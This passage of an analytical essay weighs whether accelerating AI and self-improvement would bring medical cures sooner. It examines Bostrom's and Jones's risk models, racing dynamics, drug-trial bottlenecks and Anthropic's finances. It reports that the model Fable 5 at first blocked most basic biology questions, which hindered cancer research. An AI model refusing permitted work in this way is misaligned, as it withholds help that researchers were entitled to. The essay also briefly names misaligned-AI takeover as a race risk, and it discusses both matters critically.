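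*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this use of Bostrom's reasoning. It argues that if AI replaced humanity, Earth-originating intelligence could still spread through the universe, so the result would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive now but not a loss on an astronomical scale. This reply works only for someone who thinks a civilisation of AIs would be worth roughly as much as a human one. It also doesn't change the simple calculation, which counted only those eight billion people.

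Many people don't accept that possible future people have any claim to be born. On the "person-affecting" view, what matters is how things go for people who exist or will exist anyway. Bostrom noted in 2003 that this gives speed more weight, because people alive today can benefit from future medicine only if they live to see it. Someone who holds this view has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

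### Never, now or later

Bostrom returned to this balance in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to heart surgery that may kill a patient who will die without it, rather than to Russian roulette, as some writers do. About 170,000 people die every day. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on superintelligence, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

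Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have on average about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching lengthens the average life as long as

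(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the promised lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same sum would put it at 33%.

The 97% figure assumes that the alternative is never to build superintelligence, in which case everyone now alive eventually dies without its help. Most people who want a pause don't want to rule out superintelligence forever. By Bostrom's account, even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a treaty with no end date, seem to favour building it after a very long delay. A one-year pause would lead to at most one year's deaths, so a company that quoted the 97% against it would be misusing the figure.

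Bostrom then asks how long it is worth waiting if safety work lowers the risk each year. In the simplest version, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk today, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best course is to launch at once. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. With a starting risk of 50%, it is about nine years. Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, because in one case the work is soon done and in the other waiting achieves little.

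These delays are short partly because Bostrom assumes that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years. The real death rate is 0.7% (60 million deaths among 8.2 billion people), since most people are far from old age. With that rate in the same formula, the best delay for the 20% case grows from eight months to nearly 12 years, or about ten if one allows for today's population getting older. Bostrom's assumption hardly matters when the choice is between now and never, but it more than triples the deaths expected during a delay of a few years.

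The paper tests many other assumptions. The best delay is usually longer if people care less about the distant future or are averse to gambling with their lives. It is shorter if they expect a much better life after the launch, or if the worst off are given extra weight, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

Bostrom also finds that people lose less by waiting for superintelligence if medicine advances without it. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence, postponing its launch by 50 years might make sense, because most of them would still be alive to benefit. The successes of specialised tools like AlphaFold could therefore weaken the case for hurrying, although companies tend to cite them as early examples of what faster progress would bring.

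Bostrom doesn't present the paper as a verdict on policy. The introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that he left out the perspective that puts reducing extinction risk first. In the discussion of the paper, he wrote that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct or that he holds it overall. Short summaries can leave out these limits. Jack Clark (2026) introduced the paper in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, with the headline "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but he was describing Bostrom's argument, not stating the company's position.

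### Why cures count for more than wealth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of human extinction with each year of use. Society has to decide how long to keep it running. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

In Jones's model, how long society should use the AI depends on how much people value being alive compared with being richer. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, a ratio of roughly six. In the model, society should use the AI until this ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the risk, which here is 10. The ratio rises as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying.

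How much extinction risk society should accept depends on how fast extra money loses its value. Under one standard assumption, logarithmic utility, society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If money loses its value faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), society should stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer at a 4% risk. If the AI is twice as dangerous, society should never switch it on in either case. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that with a coefficient above one, a planner should tolerate very little risk of extinction, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

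Longer lives are the "key exception" to this caution. A tenth car adds little to a rich person's life, but an extra decade of health may be worth as much as the one before it. Jones describes such gains as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that if AI halved death rates, the acceptable risk would rise from 4% to 25% or more.

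A cautious, already wealthy society has little reason to risk extinction for more wealth, but it might do so for much longer lives. This helps explain why promises of cures are useful in arguments for faster AI development. The gain in lifespan would have to be very large, though. Ending every cancer death would lower the number of deaths by about a sixth, well short of half.

Jones's basic model also has no option to wait until the AI is safer. A society might accept a 25% risk rather than go without the AI, but still prefer to spend some years lowering the risk first. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include pauses. After a correction to the code in August 2025, the results showed that a temporary pause is the best choice under some assumptions.

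### Would a delay make AI safer?

A delay saves lives only if it lowers the risk, and it might not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing, but they acknowledge in *Against racing to AGI* that slowing AI would also slow safety research if that research depends on more capable models. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work could move to less scrupulous developers or to the military. Chips and algorithms could keep improving in the meantime, causing AI to leap ahead when the pause ends. A pause that comes too early might also make people unwilling to pause again when it would help.

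These are good reasons to choose the timing and terms of a pause carefully, but they don't show that every pause is useless. Bostrom himself thinks a late pause would often be worthwhile. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop AGI quickly and then slow down before deploying it widely. He expects the fastest safety progress just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then test the system itself. In many of his models, the best choice is therefore a pause of months or a few years at that stage.

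A company could cite the first half of that advice in favour of faster self-improvement. The second half, which calls for a pause, would be harder to follow. If AI takes over its own development and progress accelerates, the stage at which Bostrom wants to pause could pass quickly. A leading company could pause on its own only for as long as its lead lasted, and Bostrom estimates that current leads are a few months. Rushing to reach that stage therefore makes sense only if someone has already arranged how to pause there.

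### Who agreed to the risk?

In Bostrom's comparison, the patient decides whether to have the operation, but with superintelligence a few companies would be deciding for everyone, and almost none of those people have agreed to it. The companies may also be more willing to gamble than the people whose lives are at stake. Jones told SIEPR that entrepreneurs who design AI may not share the average person's tolerance for risk. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take larger risks.

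One reply is that nobody consented to dying of cancer either. A ban would also impose a decision on people, including dying patients who would gladly accept the risk. Bostrom is right that their interests differ from those of the young and healthy, and counting expected lives cannot settle whose interests should prevail.

But the reply goes too far if it treats doing nothing as morally the same as imposing a new danger. Doctors may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the odds are good. A reader of *The costs of caution*, a post that makes a careful version of the argument, compared AI with gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them. The reader accepted that with caution some people will get a treatment too late, but still thought that society may choose to hold back. Eight billion people can't each give consent, so the practical question is who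 should decide for them. OpenAI said in September that the decision should rest on informed democratic choices, which is hard to reconcile with leaving it to the companies.

People who stand to gain from faster AI development don't always support it, either. Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old Swedish mathematician, is older than most of the people in Bostrom's calculation and so, on its terms, has more reason than they do to want speed. But in *Full speed ahead*, he calls acceleration "abhorrent" in the present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

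### Racing and the size of the risk

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that, other things being equal, it would be better to have the benefits of AGI sooner, including cures. But they argue that other things aren't equal in a race, because it rewards developers for putting speed before caution and leaves society less time to adapt.

They think supporters of a race between nations underrate its dangers and overlook how a country's own choice affects what its rival does. They illustrate the supporters' view with points for each outcome. A country that races alone gets 4 points and its rival 0. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. On this view, a country scores higher by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The catastrophes they say a race makes more likely include a takeover by misaligned AI, people using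 obedient AI to seize power, and a war started by a country that fears losing and wants to stop its rival, possibly before anyone has built AGI.

In the simple calculation, a very small increase in risk cancels the benefit of speed. If going a year faster would prevent a tenth of one year's deaths, it would save 6 million lives. Raising the chance of extinction by 0.07 percentage points would cause about as many expected deaths. Nobody can measure risk that precisely, so a company that claims to save lives by moving faster is judging, without being able to measure it, that the extra speed adds almost no danger.

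Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write about nations seeking a decisive advantage, and a company could in principle speed up without cutting corners on safety. But the companies most often defend their speed by pointing to rivals, and cutting corners is most tempting when they are competing.

### A patient who would rather wait

Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley, is one of the people on whose behalf others argue that delaying AI will lead to deaths. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026, she explained why she doesn't make that argument herself. At 20 she learned that she carried a mutation that greatly raises the risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. Around that time she met Dario Amodei, then a young researcher who shared her hope of using AI to detect cancer. He became her mentor and now heads Anthropic.

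Pierson is 35. A few weeks before the essay appeared, surgeons removed her ovaries, which brought on immediate menopause and ended her chance of bearing children naturally. One in four women with her mutation develops breast cancer by 40. She writes that this would be a fabulous time for a superintelligent AI to cure the disease, but that she finds herself hoping for delays.

This is partly because she doubts a cure is near. AI does best where it can experiment freely and see results immediately, as in chess, but cancer research depends on slow experiments and on patients, on whom researchers may not experiment freely. In terms of the inequality, she thinks c is small. But she is certain that AI will contribute to a cure, and says she would cheer for more powerful AI if that were its only effect. She worries more that AI is changing everything else too quickly for institutions to cope.

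Her example is the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5. The company feared people might use the model to make bioweapons, so at first it blocked most basic biology questions. This made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. In this case, a fast release with unready safeguards hindered the medical work that is supposed to justify the speed.

Pierson can't speak for every patient. Surgery has lowered her risk and she may live for decades, while someone with months to live could reasonably oppose delay. Still, she has given up more than most people who argue about delay. "I will wait a little longer for a cure," she writes in a passage quoted by Transformer, if waiting lets people approach the new world more carefully. She could die because of the delay she hopes for, which would be a form of murder by Andreessen's standard.

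## Whether faster self-improvement would bring cures sooner

The cost-of-delay argument assumes that delaying AI by a year would delay cures by about a year. It supports faster self-improvement only if medicine needs the kind of AI that self-improvement would produce and can use it about as fast as it arrives. According to Transformer, frontier companies are racing to build self-improving models on the assumption that a problem as hard as cancer requires superintelligence. A writer for the magazine The Argument agrees that thousands of superintelligent scientists working on rare diseases would be good, but asks how powerful AI must be to start helping science.

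### Why AlphaFold worked

AI's most famous success in biology came from AlphaFold, a specialised tool that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a long chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which determines what can attach to it. Drug designers usually aim at a specific protein, so it helps to know in advance whether a drug has anywhere to attach. Finding the shape used to mean freezing proteins and photographing them with an electron microscope, and a student could spend years on a handful. In July 2021, DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions for every protein in the human body, twice as many as people had worked out in about 50 years.

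DeepMind could train AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, where scientists had spent decades depositing protein sequences and their shapes. DeepMind knew exactly what the system should produce, and biologists already had ways to check whether a predicted shape was right. Emilia Javorsky, a doctor who directs the futures programme at the Future of Life Institute, told the Center for Humane Technology that AlphaFold is as much "a data story" as an AI story.

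Other medical tools succeed under the same conditions. AI is good at spotting early breast cancer because radiologists have labelled many scans. It can predict whether a new compound will be toxic because chemists have long lists of compounds with known effects on people. Javorsky says that start-ups and universities are building these tools, and none of the tools depends on superintelligence.

But understanding a protein's shape is far from understanding a disease. A single molecular fault can explain cystic fibrosis or sickle cell anaemia, but not cancer, heart disease or Alzheimer's. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, and a breast tumour sends chemical signals that prepare other organs before any of its cells spread to them. Transformer concludes that molecular problems are the easiest for AI and also the furthest from the diseases that companies promise to cure. *Τελικά η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη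 θα θεραπεύσει τον καρκίνο;* (Amprazis, 2026) reports the critics' point that AlphaFold has not led to a single cure. This is a little unfair, because DeepMind released its predictions for human proteins only five years ago and most drugs take longer than that to develop.

If specialised tools can only handle the tidy parts of biology, the rest may need a general system. But Dave Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, said that the future lies in building more and more narrow prediction models, because biology doesn't follow its rules as consistently as human language does, Angelo (2026) reported in Fortune. Ricks also said that people are "like a toddler in the language of biology", with or without AI.

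Even a general AI scientist wouldn't have to come from full self-improvement. Companies already make better general models through AI-assisted research. Self-improvement might produce such a scientist sooner, so its medical value depends on how much difference the time saved would make.

### Is intelligence the bottleneck?

In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) makes the fullest case against relying on superintelligence. Her father died of oesophageal cancer. When doctors diagnosed him, about 20% of patients survived for five years, and 14 years later the figure was 21.9%. She isn't neutral, since the head of her institute fiercely opposes recursive self-improvement. But she has worked in basic science, start-ups and clinical trials, and she wants more AI in medicine.

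Her central claim is that medicine doesn't lack intelligence. By some estimates, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and only 73 days by 2020. There are more trained scientists than laboratory benches for them to work at. Yet the number of new drugs approved each year, she says, has stayed flat for decades.

The 73-day figure must measure something like publications or data rather than understanding, because anything that doubles every 73 days grows 32-fold in a year. Medicine could easily have too many papers and still be short of good ideas. Javorsky also describes cancer mortality as largely flat. Some cancers do remain nearly as deadly as ever, but the age-adjusted American death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since the early 1990s.

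Javorsky also argues that nobody can calculate what a body will do from basic physics. She estimates that simulating one person for a week would take the age of the universe, even if computer chips covered the whole Earth. This is a weak objection to AI, because AlphaFold didn't simulate the physics of protein folding. It learned from protein structures that people had measured, and did far better than decades of careful physical modelling.

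For the same reason, her argument about data is much stronger. If AI learns biology from measurements, somebody has to take them, and many existing ones are poor. Javorsky points out that hospitals use records designed for billing, and that up to 70% of biomedical findings don't hold up when other scientists repeat the work. An AI trained on those findings would be as confident in the false ones as in the true ones. Testing more ideas on animals doesn't solve this, since 97% of treatments that cure mice fail in people.

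Some measurements would be hard to get however much money was spent. Researchers generally have to kill a cell to see what is in it, so they can't follow the same tumour cell as it becomes resistant to a drug. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that progress will also depend on "our ability to go out and gather the most useful observations". Some of those observations are inherently slow to gather. For example, a company trying to lengthen the life of a primate can't practically measure thousands of primate lifespans.

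Robots might eventually take over much of the laboratory work, and Kimmel thinks superintelligence would make that more realistic. But a factory robot repeats the same movements, while a biologist makes many small decisions based on faint signals. Nobody has built anything like the human hand, either. According to Transformer, it will take years, if not decades, before a machine can handle a wriggling mouse pup.

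A good discovery doesn't always reach patients. Researchers used AI to discover the antibiotic halicin and validated it in 2020, but patients still can't get it. Javorsky blames the economics. People take an antibiotic briefly, and doctors save the newest ones for infections that other antibiotics can't treat, so a company may never earn back the cost of the trials. A smarter AI could find more antibiotics, but that wouldn't give anyone a reason to pay for testing them.

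### Why mathematics is a poor guide

Defenders of general AI can point to mathematics, where a general model doesn't need a separate tool for each problem. General models now solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, including some that Paul Erdős left open. These results suggest that such models can do more than rearrange what people already knew. At least some of that ability would probably help biologists.

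But mathematics suits AI unusually well. Its rules are explicit, a proof needs no facts from the outside world, and a computer can check each step. As with chess in Pierson's comparison, a model can find its mistakes and try again without the long waits of cancer research.

Javorsky accepts that AI could massively accelerate mathematics and physics, but says biology is different because it has no basic rules. She probably treats physics as too similar to mathematics. Amodei notes that particle physicists already have plenty of theories but lack the data to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist might not do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The crucial difference between fields is therefore whether researchers can quickly find out that an idea is wrong, and in biology they usually can't.

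Working biologists make the same complaint about current AI. At a 2026 cancer conference, the panellist Dr Zhou predicted that generative AI would "hit a wall" because it can't predict what nobody can validate in the physical world, according to the Cancer Research Institute's *Noodling the Impact of AI on the Immunotherapy Landscape*. Salzberg writes in *AI badly needs a dose of skepticism* that nobody had independently verified any predictions from recent large models trained on DNA. An unverified prediction may still be right, but finding out takes laboratory time, and AI can produce predictions much faster than laboratories can test them.

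### What Amodei says limits intelligence

Amodei used to be a biologist, and his case for rapid cures deals with many of these obstacles. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Millions of copies work at 10 to 100 times human speed, and they can run experiments by controlling laboratory robots or telling people what to do. Amodei means a "virtual biologist" that does nearly everything a biologist does, including inventing new ways to measure things, and he complains that people imagine a tool for analysing biologists' data instead. This partly answers Javorsky, because such an AI could help produce the missing data.

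He suggests asking how much extra intelligence would help with a task if nothing else changed. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring another pilot. Five things can limit intelligence in a similar way:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace
- a lack of data
- complexity that even a very capable AI couldn't untangle
- human constraints, such as laws, ethics and habits
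- the laws of physics

Amodei expects some of these limits to loosen over time. For example, AI might find ways to use cells in a dish for experiments that now require live animals.

His prediction rests on his estimate that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which is how he gets 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. A very small number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, so he infers that skill matters more than luck. He also thinks that many discoveries could have come much sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He adds that AI could work on many discoveries at once,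 since most don't depend on one another.

The factor of ten is a guess, as Amodei says. The CRISPR example is less convincing than it looks, because missed opportunities are easy to spot once somebody has taken them, and nobody keeps a list of the ideas that brilliant people pursued for 25 years without success. His cancer forecast also goes beyond what his own comparison implies. He puts the recent fall in cancer death rates at about 2% a year, and a century at that pace would lower them by 87%. He thinks reductions of 95% or more are possible, which would take nearly 150 years at the same pace.

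Amodei's reasons for not predicting a hundredfold acceleration matter more for self-improvement. He says experiments take time, and scientists have to repeat them to learn what they can't work out by logic. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but "very skeptical" of 100 years of progress in one year. So beyond a certain point, he expects extra intelligence to increase how much medicine achieves in a decade, but not to let it achieve the same amount in a year.

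He also rejects the idea that an intelligence which "builds on itself" would solve every problem almost at once. He writes, "Intelligence may be very powerful, but it isn't magic fairy dust." His essay, one of the most influential to promise cures from AI, argues against expecting an intelligence explosion to deliver them immediately.

### The time it takes to develop one drug

Amdahl's law, which already explains why faster coding speeds up AI research less than one might expect, gives a rough measure of this limit. If f is the share of the total time that AI can speed up, and k is how many times faster it makes that part, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

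S = 1/((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with 5 years of work before anyone tests it on people and 7 years of human trials and official review. If AI makes the early work ten times faster, that work takes 6 months and the drug arrives after 7.5 years, which makes the whole process 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI did the early work instantly, the drug would still take 7 years.

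| Time before human trials | Time for trials and review | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years (no AI) | 7 years | 12 years |
| 6 months (10 times faster) | 7 years | 7.5 years |
| 18 days (100 times faster) | 7 years | 7.05 years |
| 6 months (10 times faster) | 3.5 years | 4 years |
| 6 months (10 times faster) | 1 year | 1.5 years |

Once the early work is ten times faster, further improvement in AI can save at most six more months on that stage. Halving the length of trials and review would save three and a half years. The last row uses Amodei's estimate that a drug that works really well could get through testing in about a year.

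The division into 5 and 7 years is an assumption, and real drugs vary widely. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) gives up to 15 years for the whole process. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, citing the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives several months for phase 1, several months to two years for phase 2, and one to four years for phase 3. These add up to about two to seven years, excluding the review and the gaps between trials, so seven years is realistic for a slow drug but too long for a fast one. If trials and review took only four years, the minimum would also be four.

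The same law applies to companies' smaller claims. Constantin (2026) reports in *Can AI cure cancer?* that Anthropic's founders told investors its AI can cut the time needed to write clinical trial reports "from months to minutes". If the writing used to take three months of a seven-year process, cutting it to minutes would get the drug to patients about 4% sooner.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic acknowledges that bottlenecks would remain even if AI fully improved itself. It cites Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that don't speed up limit the whole, and says that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". It expects most people to notice change only as fast as those bottlenecks allow. Anthropic also thinks that such an AI might run more productive clinical trials, but it doesn't claim that medicine would speed up as much as AI research.

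### More drugs, and better ones

The companies' best reply to the calculation above is that it covers only a single drug that works. Most drugs fail, so the wait for a cure usually depends more on how many failures come before a success than on how long one trial takes.

According to the FDA figures that AIAIAI.FYI cites, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% of those pass phase 2, and 25% to 30% of those pass phase 3, so 6% to 7% pass all three. If researchers started testing one new drug for a disease each year, and each had a 6% chance of success, they would start testing a successful one every 17 years on average. If AI let them test ten drugs a year with the same chance, the probability of at least one success each year would be 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or 46%, and they would start testing a successful drug about every two years. AI could have a similar effect by raising the pass rates. If they rose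 to 90%, 60% and 60%, about a third of drugs would succeed. In all these cases, each trial could still take seven years.

This reply deserves more weight than critics usually give it, but it rests on two optimistic assumptions. The first is that the ten drugs are independent, when they may all rely on the same mistaken theory of the disease. In that case, good ideas about the disease's causes would be more useful than extra molecules, and a general AI scientist might help most by supplying those ideas. The second is that ten times as many trials could recruit enough patients. Javorsky points out that AI can flood the system with new molecules but can't create more patients to test them on, or more tumour samples.

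### How fast can a trial be?

Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. A typical cancer drug adds a few months of life, so it takes a very large trial to tell the benefit from chance. A really effective drug would need far fewer patients. The standard formula for survival trials makes this clear. If h is the death rate with the new drug divided by the death rate with the old treatment, researchers need to observe about

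31/(ln h)²

deaths, assuming two equal groups and the usual statistical standards. For a drug that lowers the death rate by a fifth, h is 0.8 and the trial needs about 630 deaths. For one that lowers it by four-fifths, h is 0.2 and 12 deaths would be enough.

Safety testing still needs many more patients than that, and researchers have to wait for the deaths to occur before they can count them. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, told Transformer that some delays come from what a trial sets out to measure. If researchers want to know whether patients stay free of cancer for five years, they have to wait five years. In her view, improving the chance that a drug works doesn't speed up proving that it does. Amodei is right that trials of very good drugs can be smaller and that some can end sooner, but as Teslo points out, this doesn't help when the important result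 takes years to appear.

Amodei's main example of speed is the COVID vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months, though he thinks it should have taken about two. Javorsky calls COVID a poor guide because people fell ill within 7 to 10 days of exposure, so trials could quickly show whether a vaccine worked. Cancer and Alzheimer's develop over decades, and patients in those trials often need five or six years of follow-up. Scientists had also worked on mRNA technology for more than ten years before the pandemic.

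Early markers of success, such as a substance in the blood that shows whether a treatment is working, could shorten the wait. Amodei and Teslo both want better ones. Javorsky calls validating them "the highest-leverage technical problem in medicine" and thinks they could cut trials from a decade to a few years. AI may help find such markers. But to trust one, researchers need to know that patients whose marker improves live longer, and they learn this from trials that run at today's pace. Amodei and Teslo disagree more about how much evidence regulators should require from early trials.

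### When a year's delay costs a year

Amodei counts the 5 to 10 years from when powerful AI arrives. If faster self-improvement makes it arrive a year earlier, a patient might be cured a year sooner. This supports the argument that delay harms patients, as long as the lack of powerful AI is what is holding back cures.

Faster self-improvement often won't bring a cure sooner. Suppose that curing a disease requires a dataset that will take four more years to collect, and that an AI able to analyze it is two years away. Delaying the AI by a year wouldn't delay the cure, because the AI would still be ready before the data. Only a delay of more than two years would make patients wait longer. If the data already exist, though, each year of delay to the AI could delay the cure by a year.

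People can do much of this slow work without powerful AI. The UK Biobank has followed 500,000 people for about two decades with scans and detailed blood tests. Researchers have applied ordinary machine-learning methods to its data, which has led to reports that AI can predict Alzheimer's up to ten years early. Javorsky wants more projects like this and a shared national collection of cancer data. Both would be useful whether or not powerful AI arrived soon, and would reduce what patients lose if it came late.

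A supporter of faster self-improvement could reply that a much smarter AI would know which data to collect and might need far less of it. That could well be true for some diseases. If it is true only for some, delaying AI by a year would delay some cures by a year and others not at all, which lowers c, the share of deaths that earlier AI would avert.

### AI-designed drugs so far

By late 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. Such drugs are hard to count, partly because there is no agreed definition. AI can help find the protein to target, design the molecule or predict how it will behave, and a company may use the label "AI-discovered" for any of these. AIAIAI.FYI's tracker, last checked on 18 November, includes these three drugs among the most advanced.

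| Drug | Condition | What AI contributed | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | Machine learning and physics simulations helped to assess over 13,000 compounds | FDA review, with a decision due in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Scarring of the lungs | Generative AI chose the target protein and designed the molecule | Phase 3, with results expected in October 2029 |
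| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | AI optimised an antibody | Phase 3, with results expected in late 2028 or early 2029 |

In zasocitinib's two main trials, about 70% of patients who took the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% of those who took a placebo. *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reported that it also beat a rival drug in a direct comparison. But the head of research at Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered zasocitinib, said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020. The drug also targets a protein that scientists already knew about. If the FDA approves it in early 2027, approval will have come between six and seven years after the compound was identified.

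Rentosertib is a better test of what AI can do. A lead investigator says nobody had linked its target protein to scarring before. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. That is encouraging, but the trial was small and short. In September, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in what it calls the world's first phase 3 trial of a generative AI-driven drug. The trial will treat about 320 patients in China for a year. If all goes well, the investigator expects approval three to four years after the phase 3 trial began.

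Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug didn't get beyond an early trial. Bilodeau reports that AI drugs have tended to pass phase 1 more often than traditional drugs, but that the advantage may not last in later phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety and dose, so the early results suggest that AI is good at designing safe molecules. Phase 2 gives clearer evidence of whether AI has found the cause of a disease, because researchers start to see whether the drug works. Few AI drugs have reached human trials, so there is little evidence about the later phases.

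None of these drugs came from a general AI scientist of the kind Amodei describes. They show that specialised tools can produce promising medicines, but are little evidence of what a much more capable general model could do. Somebody who cites the lack of approvals as proof against today's best models is wrongly judging them by the results of older systems, and so is a company that cites AlphaFold in their favour. A drug that one of today's models designed would probably not complete its trials until the 2030s.

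People can also credit the wrong technology. When Moderna's cancer vaccine was in the news in 2026, many people in Silicon Valley said that AI was now discovering cancer vaccines. The vaccine's developers did use machine learning, but Transformer notes that phase 1 trials began in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

Many scientists find the companies' timetable for cures absurd. In August 2026, Amodei posted that he expected cures for most diseases to be within reach in five to ten years, and admitted that this might sound crazy, even to biologists. The cardiologist Eric Topol, interviewed for The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*, considers himself a "superfan" of Demis Hassabis. But according to Huffington's *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype* (2026), he pointed out that common diseases such as diabetes, Alzheimer's and heart disease still have no cures,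 and said there was "no precedent" for new drugs changing everything in five or ten years. Huffington adds that the way people live accounts for an estimated 80% of chronic disease and early death. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied to a video Anthropic made for investors that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible.

Amodei argues that AI will be unprecedented, so a lack of precedent doesn't settle the question. The length of trials is a more serious problem for his timetable. If trials and review take seven years, a cure must enter human trials by the end of 2029 for patients to have it by the end of 2036. If a very effective drug could get through in one year, as Amodei hopes, it could enter trials as late as the end of 2035. That would save six years, whereas once the early stages of developing a drug are already ten times faster,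 unlimited further progress in AI could save only another half-year on them.

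## What the promise earns the companies

Amodei made his boldest forecast of cures in a video for people deciding whether to buy shares in Anthropic. That setting suggests that such a promise could help a company raise money to buy computing power. Computing power speeds up self-improvement, and the better models bring in revenue that pays for more computing, in a cycle that doesn't require anyone to lie.

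The evidence is good for the later steps and fairly poor for the first, which is the only one that involves cures.

### From money to better models

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began marketing the shares two weeks later. Anthropic (2026) proposed to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees. The whole offering could reach $74 billion, including shares sold by existing owners and extra shares that the banks could choose to buy. That is less than the $86 billion SpaceX raised in June. AP's *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) had cited reports of up to $100 billion.

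AP suggests a need for cash may explain Anthropic's hurry. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that the company still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but Garfinkle (2026) attributes most of it to an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*.

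Anthropic isn't short of money today, but its plans will require far more. Garfinkle puts its planned spending on computing at up to $567 billion, and Mowshowitz counts commitments of roughly $800 billion. The money on hand would cover between a sixth and a quarter of that, and the rest has to come from customers or investors. *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (Collins, 2026) quotes a phrase about investments "that may seem irresponsibly large at first glance".

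| Anthropic's money in 2026 | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first half | $16.3 billion | Garfinkle |
| Revenue, third quarter | $17.0 billion | Anthropic |
| Computing for model research and development, first half | $9.7 billion | Garfinkle |
| Marketing, first half | Over $3 billion | Garfinkle |
| Money on hand | $131 billion | Mowshowitz |

Anthropic spent about 60% as much on computing for model research and development as it earned in that half-year. The money pays for training runs and experiments, which any company that trains models needs, so it isn't a budget for self-improvement. But Claude now does much of this work. By the time of the prospectus, it was writing over 90% of the company's code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). If METR is right that Anthropic is improving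 its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, then its spending on computing already buys some acceleration.

The quality of a company's models also affects its revenue quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% from the second quarter to the third, which Mowshowitz considers slow for the company. He thinks customers found its models weaker than OpenAI's at the time, though he mentions that others blame the season. If he is right, a few months of weaker models were enough to slow its growth. A company in that position has a strong reason to speed up its research, whether or not anyone promises to cure disease.

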